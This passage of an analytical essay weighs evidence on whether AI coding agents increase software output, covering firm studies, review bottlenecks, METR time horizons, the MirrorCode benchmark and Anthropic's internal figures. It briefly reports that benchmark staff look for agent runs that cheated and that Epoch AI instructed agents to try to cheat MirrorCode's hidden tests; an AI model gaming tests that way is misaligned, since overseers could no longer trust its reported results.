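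Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting both completed projects or features and tasks marked as resolved, which happens once the code is in use. Neither count rose significantly after companies adopted agents, and the results rule out a rise in output of more than 12 percent. They also used a model to predict how long each task would take an engineer, and found no change in task size. This makes it less likely that companies were finishing the same number of much larger tasks.

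Their data also show that after companies adopted agents, code reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, a French news report on the study, says that review time rose 49 percent and requests for revisions nearly doubled. This is better evidence for a human bottleneck than the public GitHub data, where researchers had to infer the bottleneck from the pattern of losses. In these companies, pull requests increased about as much as commits, but most of the gain disappeared between the pull request and the finished task. Another company study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), makes the same diagnosis in its title.

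Public projects may be coping differently, by reviewing code less strictly. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 repositories that had adopted agents and found that reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. The same happened among 228 developers in repositories without agent activity, so agents in a particular project were not the cause. If reviewers everywhere are becoming less strict, more code will get through, and releases could rise without AI taking over any reviewing. Those releases might be lower in quality, although Awan also found that developers in projects with agents tested their code slightly more.

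### Better models and more commits

A tool's effect can change after people adopt it, because its maker can replace the underlying model. Demirer and colleagues estimated the effect on commits at three points after adoption, and the changes over time differed between tools.

| Tool | Weeks 1–10 | Weeks 11–20 | Weeks 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 61% | 40% | 36% |
| Claude Code | 186% | 140% | 199% |
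| Copilot's agent mode | 107% | 51% | 43% |
| Codex adopters' other work | 107% | 74% | 94% |

The effect of autocomplete settled after the early excitement wore off, while the effect of Claude Code fell and then rose past its starting point. Developers might have become more skilled at using Claude Code, or the models might have improved. To separate these explanations, the study looked at the earliest adopters of Claude Code, for whom time since adoption closely matches calendar date. Their gains rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025.

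Gradual learning would not produce a sudden rise nine months after people started, so the new model is the more likely cause. Early users of autocomplete, whose tool kept the same model throughout the period studied, had no late rise. Demirer and colleagues also cite a study of Cursor, an AI code editor, in which users sent agents 44 percent more messages per week after the release of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, mostly for more complex tasks. Still, one sharp rise after one release is weak evidence for a general rule. An earlier upgrade, Opus 4.1, had no visible effect of this kind, and the gains from Copilot's agent mode kept shrinking.

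This means that an estimate of a coding tool's effect can go out of date within months, even if nobody new adopts the tool. The analysis stops at the beginning of February 2026, so the results for weeks 21 to 30 include only people who adopted an agent by early September 2025. Those who adopted from July onwards reached these weeks after Opus 4.5 was released, so the results include some of its effect, but not the effect of any model released after the analysis ends. The study also tracked the effect of new models only on commits, so it does not show whether releases rose after November 2025 as well, which matters more for forecasting software output.

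### Adding agents to projects that already use AI

The total effect of 180 percent on commits is the sum of the gains from the three generations of tools. Adding them is reasonable only if each new tool helps about as much when developers already have the earlier ones. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) tested this on whole projects. It compared public repositories where agents were the first visible AI tool with others where developers had already been using an AI code editor such as Cursor, and matched both groups with similar repositories that had not adopted agents.

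| Change after adopting agents | Agents came first (401 repositories) | AI editor came first (117 repositories) |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | up 36% | up 3% |
| Lines added | up 77% | down 6% |
| Warnings from automatic code checks | up 18% | up 19% |
| Complexity of the code | up 35% | up 43% |

In projects that already used an AI editor, agents appear to have added almost nothing on average, but the sample is small and the margin of error for commits runs from a fall of 14 percent to a rise of 23 percent. These projects were also larger and more popular, with an average of about 8,100 stars (users' bookmarks) against 1,500 in the other group, so getting changes accepted may be harder. By 2025, editors like Cursor also included supervised agents, so these projects may show the effect of adding an unattended agent when developers already have a supervised one. Demirer and colleagues estimated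 that this step increased commits by 34 percent, still well above the 3 percent found here.

The gap could exist partly because the two studies followed different things. A developer who starts using an agent may spend more time on the project where it works well and neglect another, or start new projects of her own. Her total commits would rise, but those in an established repository might not. The number of projects a person works on did rise in Demirer and colleagues' data.

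The rise in complexity can worsen the review bottleneck, because complex code is harder to read and reviewers need more time for each change. It also makes later changes to the same program harder. In the projects where agents came first, complexity was about 21 percent higher in the month of adoption and 49 percent higher five months later, when the initial surge in commits had faded. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a few of their measurements differed between the two groups before adoption, so the exact sizes are uncertain. But if agents do leave projects with code that is slower to review, developers will lose some of the time saved in writing it in later months, and a study that stops after thirty weeks would miss much of that lost time.

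## How large a software project can AI complete?

Studies that average over thousands of developers measure how much a tool typically helps, which may be far less than the most it can do. The largest program AI agents have finished is better evidence of that maximum. The size of that program may also rise well before the number of software releases does, because one success is enough to set a record.

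Suppose a team shows in January that agents can write a good spreadsheet program in a week for $20,000. That sets a new record for the largest project completed by AI, but it adds only one new app. Other people then have to hear about it, find the money and learn how to direct the agents. If 10,000 of them have done so by the following January, the record came a year before the rise in new apps. The rise might also never come, if the team's success depended on something most people lack, such as an expert who spent a month preparing the tests.

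### Measuring tasks in human time

Time horizons express what a model can do in human working time, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out how the organisation estimates them:

1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score.
2. It pays professionals to attempt most of them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times.
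3. It runs an AI agent on each task six times, and staff look for runs in which the agent cheated.
4. It fits a curve linking the agent's success rate to the human time.

The curve is a logistic one, which is easiest to read in terms of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure):

odds of success = (h / t)ᵏ

Here, t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50 percent horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and k measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours and an 80 percent horizon of 70 minutes, which makes k about 0.6. The curve then predicts that the model will succeed at 93 percent of ten-minute tasks and about a third of 40-hour ones. Because success falls gradually, a model with a 12-hour horizon can still fail at short tasks and succeed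 at much longer ones.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

Malo and colleagues fitted a trend to the leading models since 2023 and found that the 50 percent horizon doubled about every 129 days, or grew sevenfold a year. Progress from one model to the next is less regular. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, the 50 percent horizon doubled but the 80 percent horizon hardly changed.

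METR (2026) explains that the horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, though people often mistake it for how long an AI can work alone. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. The human times come from people who are new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day, so someone who knows the code well would need less time. An agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance at every two-hour task. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

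### Tasks longer than 16 hours

In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, which applies to the last row of the table. The main reason is a shortage of long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, it had 228 tasks. Only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those and relied on estimates for the rest. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 61 hours, so the data can't show whether that model was far ahead of Opus 4.5 or level with it.

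With so few long tasks, choices in the analysis also matter more. In March, METR (2026) fixed an error in how it fitted the curves, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and changed older ones less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. If the human times were off by as much as people's times typically differ, the horizons could rise or fall by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, so the growth rate is much more certain than any single model's horizon.

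Equal growth in the time tasks take people may still not mean equal growth in AI ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If he is right, models improved more between 2024 and early 2026 than a straight line on METR's chart suggests.

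METR did not change its published series for six months after the May warning. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on a new set with longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) says that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. That is close to the earlier rate. However, most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates, so METR has extended the range of task lengths without solving the problem that made the old figures unreliable.

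### Rebuilding a program without seeing its code

Another way to test AI on long projects is to have it build a copy of an existing program. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, developed such a test with METR. In April, Rein (2026) announced the first results in *MirrorCode*. The test has 25 target programs, including file utilities, compression tools and interpreters (programs that run code written in a particular language).

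The agent can run the original program any number of times, with any input, and see the output. It also gets the documentation and some example tests, but not the source code or internet access. It has to design and write the whole program, sometimes in a different programming language from the original. While it works, it can check its version against the example tests.

The researchers then copy the finished code to a separate machine and run it on hundreds or thousands of tests. On average, 34 percent of the tests are hidden from the agent, so a program that only stored the right answers to the visible ones would fail. A task counts as solved only if the program's output exactly matches the original's on every test. The original program isn't on the scoring machine, so the copy can't call it. Epoch AI also instructed agents to try to cheat, and none succeeded.

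The best-known result concerns gotree, a set of more than 40 commands for working with evolutionary trees that has about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. The researchers believe a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best copies passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed on an unusual case in a command that edits dates. Gotree therefore remains unsolved under the benchmark's rule, although few users would notice the difference. The human time is less certain than the test result because it is an estimate, and its upper end is more than eight times its lower end.

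All the target programs are open source, so their code was probably in the models' training data. The researchers checked whether the models had memorised it. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed on some that did, so memorisation can't fully explain the results. Epoch AI accepts that it may still have helped. The failures on memorised programs don't rule this out, because larger programs are harder to rebuild and may also be better known, and so more likely to be memorised.

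*ProgramBench* (2026) provides some independent support. It also gives agents a working program and its documentation, and its targets range from a single code file to more than 5,000. An AI agent writes the tests after exploring the original program and its source code. In August, Claude Opus 5 fully rebuilt nine of the programs, more than four times the previous best, including the database sqlite and the video tool ffmpeg, according to The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to August 13, 2026* (2026). A program counts as fully rebuilt if the copy passes all the tests. Ffmpeg handles so many video formats and settings that even thousands of tests can cover only part of what it does.

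### Two sets of MirrorCode scores

When Epoch AI published the full benchmark in June, Opus 4.7 led with 56 percent of tasks solved, followed by GPT-5.5 with 44 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 32 percent. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, no model solved any of the largest tasks, though models that failed typically passed at least 90 percent of the tests. Epoch AI estimated that the best models of a year earlier would have scored about 30 percent.

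Epoch AI's regularly updated leaderboard, on which the benchmark is still not fully solved, uses different settings.

| | Paper, June 2026 | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | All 25 | The 15 medium and large ones |
| Languages the agent writes in | Six for small and medium programs | Two per program, usually Go and Ada |
| Budget per attempt | 1 billion tokens, except on large programs | 10 billion tokens |
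| Time limit | None | 7 days |

Leaving out the small programs makes a large difference to the score by itself. Suppose a model rebuilds all ten small programs and four of the other 15, and every program counts equally. The same model scores 56 percent on the full set and 27 percent on the leaderboard's 15 programs.

The other differences could raise or lower scores. Ten times as many tokens should help with medium-sized programs, while the time limit should hurt on the longest ones. One attempt at a large program took 19 days and cost $2,600, but the leaderboard would have stopped it after a week. Half of the leaderboard's tasks also use a language with relatively little code for models to learn from, usually Ada. Anyone who compares a June score with a later leaderboard score could mistake the effects of these changes for progress or decline.

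### Six large projects

Benchmarks limit how people may help the AI, but in most public projects people choose the goal, set up the tests and step in when they like.

*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), from the company behind the Cursor editor, describes how hundreds of agents spent about a week writing a web browser. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic describes how he had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* (2026) describes an internal product whose engineers wrote none of the code by hand.

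Later projects were bigger or more practical. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) described moving Bun, which runs JavaScript programs, to Rust. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, covers GitHub's rewrite of the software that runs its Copilot agent. Malo and colleagues studied the Craft suite, twelve open-source programs modelled on commercial products such as Photoshop, Word and AutoCAD.

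| Project | Lines | Time | People's part | AI cost | Tests or checks | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's browser | over 1 million | about a week | Set the goal and built the agent system | | Displayed some pages, with faults | Demonstration |
| Anthropic's C compiler | 100,000 | two weeks | One researcher designed the tests | about $20,000 | 99% on most compiler test suites; compiled Linux | Demonstration |
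| OpenAI's internal product | about 1 million | five months | Three engineers, later seven | | Agents wrote and ran tests | Hundreds of staff |
| Bun port | 535,000 in the original | 11 days | One engineer supervised | | Original available for comparison | Bun already had users |
| GitHub's Copilot rewrite | over 800,000 | 3.5 months | One engineer led, with a team behind | about $120,000 | Original available for comparison | Software behind a GitHub product |
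| Craft suite | 2.6 million | 12 days | Its authors and many outside contributors | | 30,928 test functions | 4.1 million file downloads |

The amount of human work varies greatly between these projects. OpenAI's engineers put in at least 15 person-months, so their project shows what a small team can build with agents but gives little evidence of what agents can do alone. The AI bill for GitHub's rewrite excludes the pay of the engineer who led it, but that engineer estimated that the work would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

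Malo and colleagues point out that the Craft suite's 4.1 million downloads include automatic updates and supporting files, so they don't show how many people use the programs. The 2,075 outsiders who reported problems or asked for features are better evidence of interest. The 12 days cover only the public history. Some repositories contain imported commits that are older than the repositories themselves, so work may have begun earlier.

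### What 2.6 million lines are worth

The Craft suite has 26 times as many lines of code as the C compiler. But the compiler could build Linux, an operating system with tens of millions of lines, while the Craft developers rated their programs a median of 50 percent ready for real work. They label nine of the twelve programs alpha and the other three pre-alpha, an even earlier stage. Cursor's browser had ten times as many lines as the compiler but did its job less well than the compiler did.

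Line counts can overstate how much human work a project represents. If a person needs 2 to 17 weeks to write gotree's 16,000 lines, the Craft suite's 2.6 million lines would take about 6 to 54 years at the same rate. This estimate assumes that every line does as much as a line of gotree, but agents tend to write wordy code and may add hundreds of lines for a feature that doesn't work yet.

The compiler, OpenAI's product and GitHub's rewrite each grew by about 7,000 lines a day on average, while the browser grew by about 140,000 and the Craft suite by about 220,000. The three slower projects had to pass a demanding set of tests or serve real users. Bun is an exception to this rough pattern. Its agents translated nearly 50,000 lines of the original a day, but they had a complete program to work from. Six projects are too few to establish a rule, but a very high line count over a few days is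 a reason to ask how much of the code anyone has checked.

Better measures of size would be the number of functions that pass an independent test, or the time a skilled person would need to produce something equally good. Both take more effort than counting lines, which is presumably why announcements so often emphasize the line count.

### Checking a copy against the original

Suppose an agent rebuilds an app that reminds people to water their plants. It can enter the same plants in the old and new versions and compare the reminders. Any difference is probably a mistake, and the agent can find thousands of such differences overnight without asking anyone. If the app is new, someone has to decide whether reminders should stop when it rains before the agent can test whether the app handles rain correctly.

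The C compiler project benefited from this kind of comparison. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same fault while compiling Linux, Carlini had them compile most of its files with GCC, an established compiler, and only the rest with their own. If Linux then failed, the fault had to be in the files their compiler had handled. This let the agents work on different faults at the same time. A team inventing a new kind of program has no established program to compare it with.

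A port such as Bun's is easier still, because the agents can read the original code as well as run it. In MirrorCode, agents can't see the code, but they can run the original program to find the correct output for any input. The results are therefore good evidence of how well AI can rebuild programs, but weaker evidence of how well it can design them.

A copy can also pass a comparison and still be worse than the original in ways the tests don't measure. Carlini's compiler passed nearly all its tests, but the programs it produced were less efficient than those GCC produces with every optimisation switched off. MirrorCode compares only outputs, so a copy could pass while being hard to maintain. The Craft developers face a different problem, because much of what people value in Photoshop is how it feels to use, and comparing text output can't measure that.

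### Successes get the publicity

Cursor, OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub all sell coding tools, so they have more reason to publicise large projects that worked than ones that didn't. Anthropic also owns Bun. Malo and colleagues chose the Craft suite because it was unusually fast and visible, and they say it is not representative.

If 100 teams each attempt a huge project and each has a 3 percent chance of success, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one succeeds. Readers who hear only about the winner can't tell whether such attempts rarely succeed or nearly always do. One genuine success is enough to show that AI can complete such a project, but forecasters of software releases also need to know the success rate, because a 90 percent rate would add many more programs than a 3 percent rate.

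Fixed benchmarks avoid most of this problem. MirrorCode's leaderboard scores count all three runs of each task, including the failures. Public projects could be almost as informative if developers announced their goals and spending limits in advance and then reported the result, whatever it was.

### Cotra's case for updating

Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress and works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best 50 percent horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of more than 40. Within weeks she thought this was much too low. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, published in Planned Obsolescence, gives her reasons. Opus 4.6 already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software engineering tasks at least some of the time. Agents had also written a browser and a C compiler and ported a large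 game, work that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than people had expected from the agents' measured horizons. She guessed that the horizon would instead pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

Her larger argument concerns what happens after that:

1. A one-hour task, such as finding one bug, is nearly impossible to divide among several people, but a project lasting months divides fairly well.
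2. So a very long project is mostly a collection of tasks that each take a few weeks at most.
3. So agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of almost any size, with some agents managing and others carrying out the parts.

If this is right, the size of project AI can complete will grow slowly until agents can handle a typical part of a project, then very quickly, rather than continuing to grow smoothly. Cotra doubts that the argument fully works. Good developers keep the whole project in mind while working on their part, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough that they wouldn't need to might itself take two months. But agents are cheap and patient, so they could keep far more detailed plans and records than human teams do.

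MirrorCode offers a partial test of her argument. A reader of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) complained that MirrorCode's programs are mostly collections of small, standard functions, well suited to AI. If so, they should be easy to divide, yet in June no model could finish a large one. Small errors may explain this. If a program has 100 parts and an agent gets each right 99 percent of the time, it gets the whole program right 37 percent of the time, and with 500 parts, less than 1 percent. Dividing a project doesn't help unless the agents can also find the faulty parts. In August Opus 5 passed every *ProgramBench* test for sqlite and ffmpeg, so AI could soon complete at least some large programs.

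The best reply to Cotra is that the browser and the compiler are real achievements but show little about ordinary work, because people knew in advance what the finished programs should do and could check whether they did it. Recent models do much worse without those advantages. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading models in November on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee. METR had models design AI evaluations that its researchers might use, and Faisal reports that staff judged none of the evaluations good enough. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that, at an 80 percent success rate, horizons derived from METR's measurements are 33 to 41 times longer than those OpenAI and Google found in their own work.

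The reply is convincing about research and other work where people disagree about what counts as a good result. It is less convincing about software, because much useful programming consists of ports, rewrites, copies of existing products and small tools with a clear purpose. Agents could produce much more of these without learning to choose good research questions. Cotra had also limited her claim of horizons beyond 100 hours in early 2026 to extremely well-specified work. For METR's less precise tasks, a horizon of one working week in November is already at the top of her January range, though well short of her next guess of 100 hours.

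Her argument is therefore good reason for forecasters to expect more rewrites and clones, but much less reason to expect a matching rise in original products. The Craft suite could test this further. Its programs should move steadily from half ready to finished if agents can keep dividing the remaining work into parts they can check. If the code keeps growing but the programs stay half ready, finishing them requires something that more agents and more code can't provide.

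## What do companies' internal figures show?

The Craft suite's growth was publicly visible, but public counts exclude private software, such as an airline's crew-scheduling system, a warehouse team's stock dashboard or an accountant's script for matching invoices.

Most in-house developers also say they build small private programs. Malo and colleagues cite the 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which 13,338 people described the software they build for their own organisations. Of these, 77.3 percent build small scripts and 63.0 percent build tools for their team. People in other jobs can now build such programs too. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, reports that people in every major occupation succeed at coding tasks.

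A company's public code can also be a poor guide to its internal use of AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds traces of AI in 17 percent of pull requests by the end of its study period, across public repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. Anthropic attributes more than 90 percent of its internal code to Claude. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because they count different things and AI-written code often carries no trace, but the gap between them is wide.

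### Share of code, code per engineer and AI-led research

Anthropic has published three kinds of internal figure, each of which can rise without the company finishing more software.

| Measure | Figure | Period | What else could raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code contributions written by Claude | over 90% | September 2026 | Engineers hand over the typing but finish no more |
| Code per engineer per day | over 45 times the 2024 average | July to September 2026 | Wordier code, or work of little value |
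| Share of AI research and development that Claude leads | 26% | August 2026 | Claude takes on extra small tasks |

The two figures about code come from Anthropic's amended IPO filing with the US financial regulator, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). False statements in such a filing can bring penalties, so the numbers are unlikely to be invented, but the company still chose what to count.

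In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explained the method behind an earlier figure. In May, the company could attribute more than 80 percent of the lines merged into its production code to Claude. People typed only part of the rest, because the company's records have gaps and the remaining lines include files that other programs generated. Anthropic's leaders were already quoting 90 percent or more, but they included scripts and experimental code. The September figure could therefore reflect a real rise since May, a broader definition of code, or both.

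Claude's share of the code and the total amount of code can be checked against each other. Suppose an engineer wrote 100 lines a day in 2024 and now produces 45 times as much, or 4,500 lines. If Claude writes 90 percent of them, 450 remain, which is 4.5 times what the engineer wrote before. Engineers who have handed most of their typing to Claude are unlikely to be typing that much more, so many of the 450 lines are probably generated files or AI work that the records missed. If the engineer still typed 100 lines and Claude wrote the rest, Claude's share would be about 98 percent.

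This example also shows why AI's share of code is a poor measure of growth once that share is high. If people write 100 lines a day by hand, an AI share of 90 percent means 1,000 lines in total, and a share of 98 percent means 5,000. The total grows fivefold, but the share rises by only eight percentage points.

Code per engineer has the opposite problem, because it can grow without limit. In June, Anthropic put the second-quarter figure at 8 times the 2024 level, so the filing's figure of 45 times implies more than a fivefold rise in one quarter. GitHub's commits took a year to rise that much. Some of the jump could be real, since Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on its main internal platform at any one time in August. But Anthropic may also have changed what it counts, and a few engineers running large groups of agents could raise the average. The headline of TecStudio's *Claude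 já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) presents the figure as a 45-fold increase in productivity, but the figure only measures the amount of code.

The 26 percent figure measures who directs the work. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says its AI model Claude is helping to build the next* (2026) explains that Claude "leads" a task if it can do most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. The scale comes from Epoch AI, but Anthropic's own models did the rating. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* (2026) reports that the share was 1 percent in March. It also reports that AI collaborated on more than 90 percent of the research work in August, and that Claude did none of that work fully autonomously.

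Even an accurate share of tasks led by Claude would not show how much faster the research was going. Suppose researchers lead 100 equally weighted tasks a month, and Claude then takes on 35 small extra ones. Claude now leads 26 percent of the tasks, but the researchers still lead 100. If Claude had instead taken over 26 percent of the original work and finished it instantly, the research would go about 1.35 times as fast.

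### How much faster did the research go?

Anthropic said in June that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Estimates closer to the research itself are much lower.

| What the estimate covers | Date | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer, compared with 2024 | April to June 2026 | 8 times |
| Staff's own output, compared with having no AI | March 2026 | about 4 times |
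| Speed of research, compared with having no AI | August 2026 | less than twice |
| Pace of model improvement, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | October 2026 | about twice |

The fourfold estimate is the median answer from 130 research staff, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. The August estimate, from the company's risk report, is that AI has made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

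METR provided the October estimate after an 11-week investigation. It reviewed test results for released and unreleased models, along with data on computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of that rise, which is roughly consistent with Anthropic's view in August.

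However, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders can't fully check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

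Code output can rise eightfold while research speeds up less than twofold. Suppose a researcher spends half her week coding and half planning experiments and interpreting results, and every experiment needs the same amount of each. If coding became instant, she could run twice as many experiments, so she would produce at most twice as much code. An eightfold rise means either that AI also sped up the planning and interpretation, or that each experiment now comes with far more code.

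Thomas Kwa of METR used this kind of model to estimate how much Anthropic's researchers had gained, though some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusions. One person discussing his post described how code output could grow faster than progress, because teams can test more product ideas in code but find good ones about as often as before.

Some of the extra code is valuable even though it doesn't lead to a new product. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years, which suggests that nobody would otherwise have done it.

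### An order to double output

Most software companies don't build AI models, and their engineers have less experience with them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by Hao He and colleagues, studies a more typical, mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company put no limit on spending on AI tools, so its results are closer to a best case than an average one.

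The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the firm reached its target in the tenth month.

Very little changed when the order went out, but developers submitted more pull requests once they began using AI, and still more as their use increased. The researchers compared each developer with her own earlier record and split the gain as of April 2026 into three parts.

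| Part of the change | Log points | Multiplies pull requests by |
|---|---|---|
| Starting to use AI | +14 | 1.15 |
| Accumulated use of AI | +45 | 1.57 |
| Remaining effect of the order | −5 | 0.95 |
| Combined | +54 | 1.72 |

The researchers prefer a more cautious estimate of 1.46, which compares developers only with colleagues in the same month. The accumulated-use figure is less reliable than the others because productive developers generate more AI code by doing more work. Still, AI plausibly explains a large part of the doubling.

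Better models may also explain some of it, but the study couldn't isolate their effect. When the researchers tested a made-up model release dated August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. The study therefore doesn't independently support Demirer and colleagues' finding of a sharp rise after Opus 4.5.

The gain also depended on the age of the code. Starting to use AI raised pull requests by 44 percent in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, an increase that could be due to chance. If other firms are similar, new products should show the effects of AI before long-established systems do.

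Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose by about 70%. Claude Code spending per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold, to about $19.

### What a target does to a measurement

When managers turn a measure of people's work into a target, it tends to stop being a good measure. Economists call this Goodhart's law. For example, a developer who used to submit each bug fix together with its test could double her pull requests by submitting them separately, without doing any more work. She might also choose easy tasks or neglect work that the target doesn't count.

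Hao He and colleagues looked for signs of this in four ways:

1. Timing: the increase followed each developer's adoption of AI, whereas pressure from the order should have affected everyone at once.
2. Size: the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, but splitting work should have made it smaller.
3. Type: new features rose 2.1 times and bug fixes 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, so routine work did not account for the increase.
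4. Hours: developers were active on about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

The timing is the most convincing of these checks, although a developer could have started splitting her work into smaller pull requests in the same month she started using AI. The size check is weaker, because AI's wordier code could keep pull requests long even if developers were splitting their work. Some of the extra bug fixes may also correct faults in the new code. Gaming probably doesn't explain the doubling, but the checks can't show how much the extra code was worth.

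The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. This is reassuring about obvious failures, but people reverse a change only when they notice a problem, and they were checking less carefully. The number of pull requests had tripled while the number of reviewers had grown by half.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
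| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

The firm's target rewarded developers for submitting code but not for reviewing it, which may have made this worse. The target can't be the only cause, since Awan found reviews becoming more permissive in public repositories as well. AI reviewers could make up for some of the lost human attention. Anthropic estimated that its automatic reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website.

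Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for lines of code, so its figures should be less exposed to this problem. But it plans to regularly publish the share of its research that is led by AI. Investors may see a high share as a strength, while governments may see it as a reason to slow the company down, so Anthropic could have an incentive to push the number either way. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will let independent evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company, which would help provided they can publish what they find.

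### Building instead of buying

If firms are building many more private tools, they should eventually buy less software. McKinsey, a consulting firm, surveyed organisations in 97 countries in May and June 2026. Of the 1,719 respondents, 32% said their organisation had decided against buying at least one product or feature because it could build the same thing with coding agents.

McKinsey's survey measured only whether a company had decided at least once to build a product instead of buying it, so a high percentage could reflect a small shift. If 100 companies each considered buying 50 products, and 32 of them each decided to build one instead, the survey result would be 32 percent, but the companies would have forgone less than 1 percent of the purchases. The figures also don't show how much money was involved or whether the replacements worked.

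In the Stack Overflow survey, only 18.6 percent of people building in-house software said they were replacing paid vendors. This is consistent with McKinsey's figure, because a company with 100 such developers counts as having forgone a purchase even if only one of them replaces a product. The answers also suggest that most in-house tools do jobs the company wasn't buying software for, so software sales could hold steady even while firms build much more of their own.

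Malo and colleagues compared yearly Homebrew installs of several programs, and the figures give little sign that people are abandoning commercial products. Installs of Postman, which developers use to test connections between programs, rose from 63,350 in 2019 to 139,258 in 2026. Installs of the note-taking program Notion rose from 6,140 to 60,782, and its open-source rival AppFlowy reached 2.4 percent of Notion's total. Bruno, an open-source alternative to Postman, reached 54 percent of Postman's installs, but it existed before ChatGPT. Homebrew's figures cover only Mac users who share their data, and an install isn't a paid subscription.

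Some outside contractors may already be losing work to tools that firms build themselves. The freelance marketplace Fiverr had 21.9 percent fewer active buyers in its latest reported quarter than a year earlier, and its management partly blamed AI. Upwork, a competitor, lost 4.1 percent of its clients. Both declines are consistent with firms replacing contractors this way, but both sites sell many services besides programming.

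### What national accounts record

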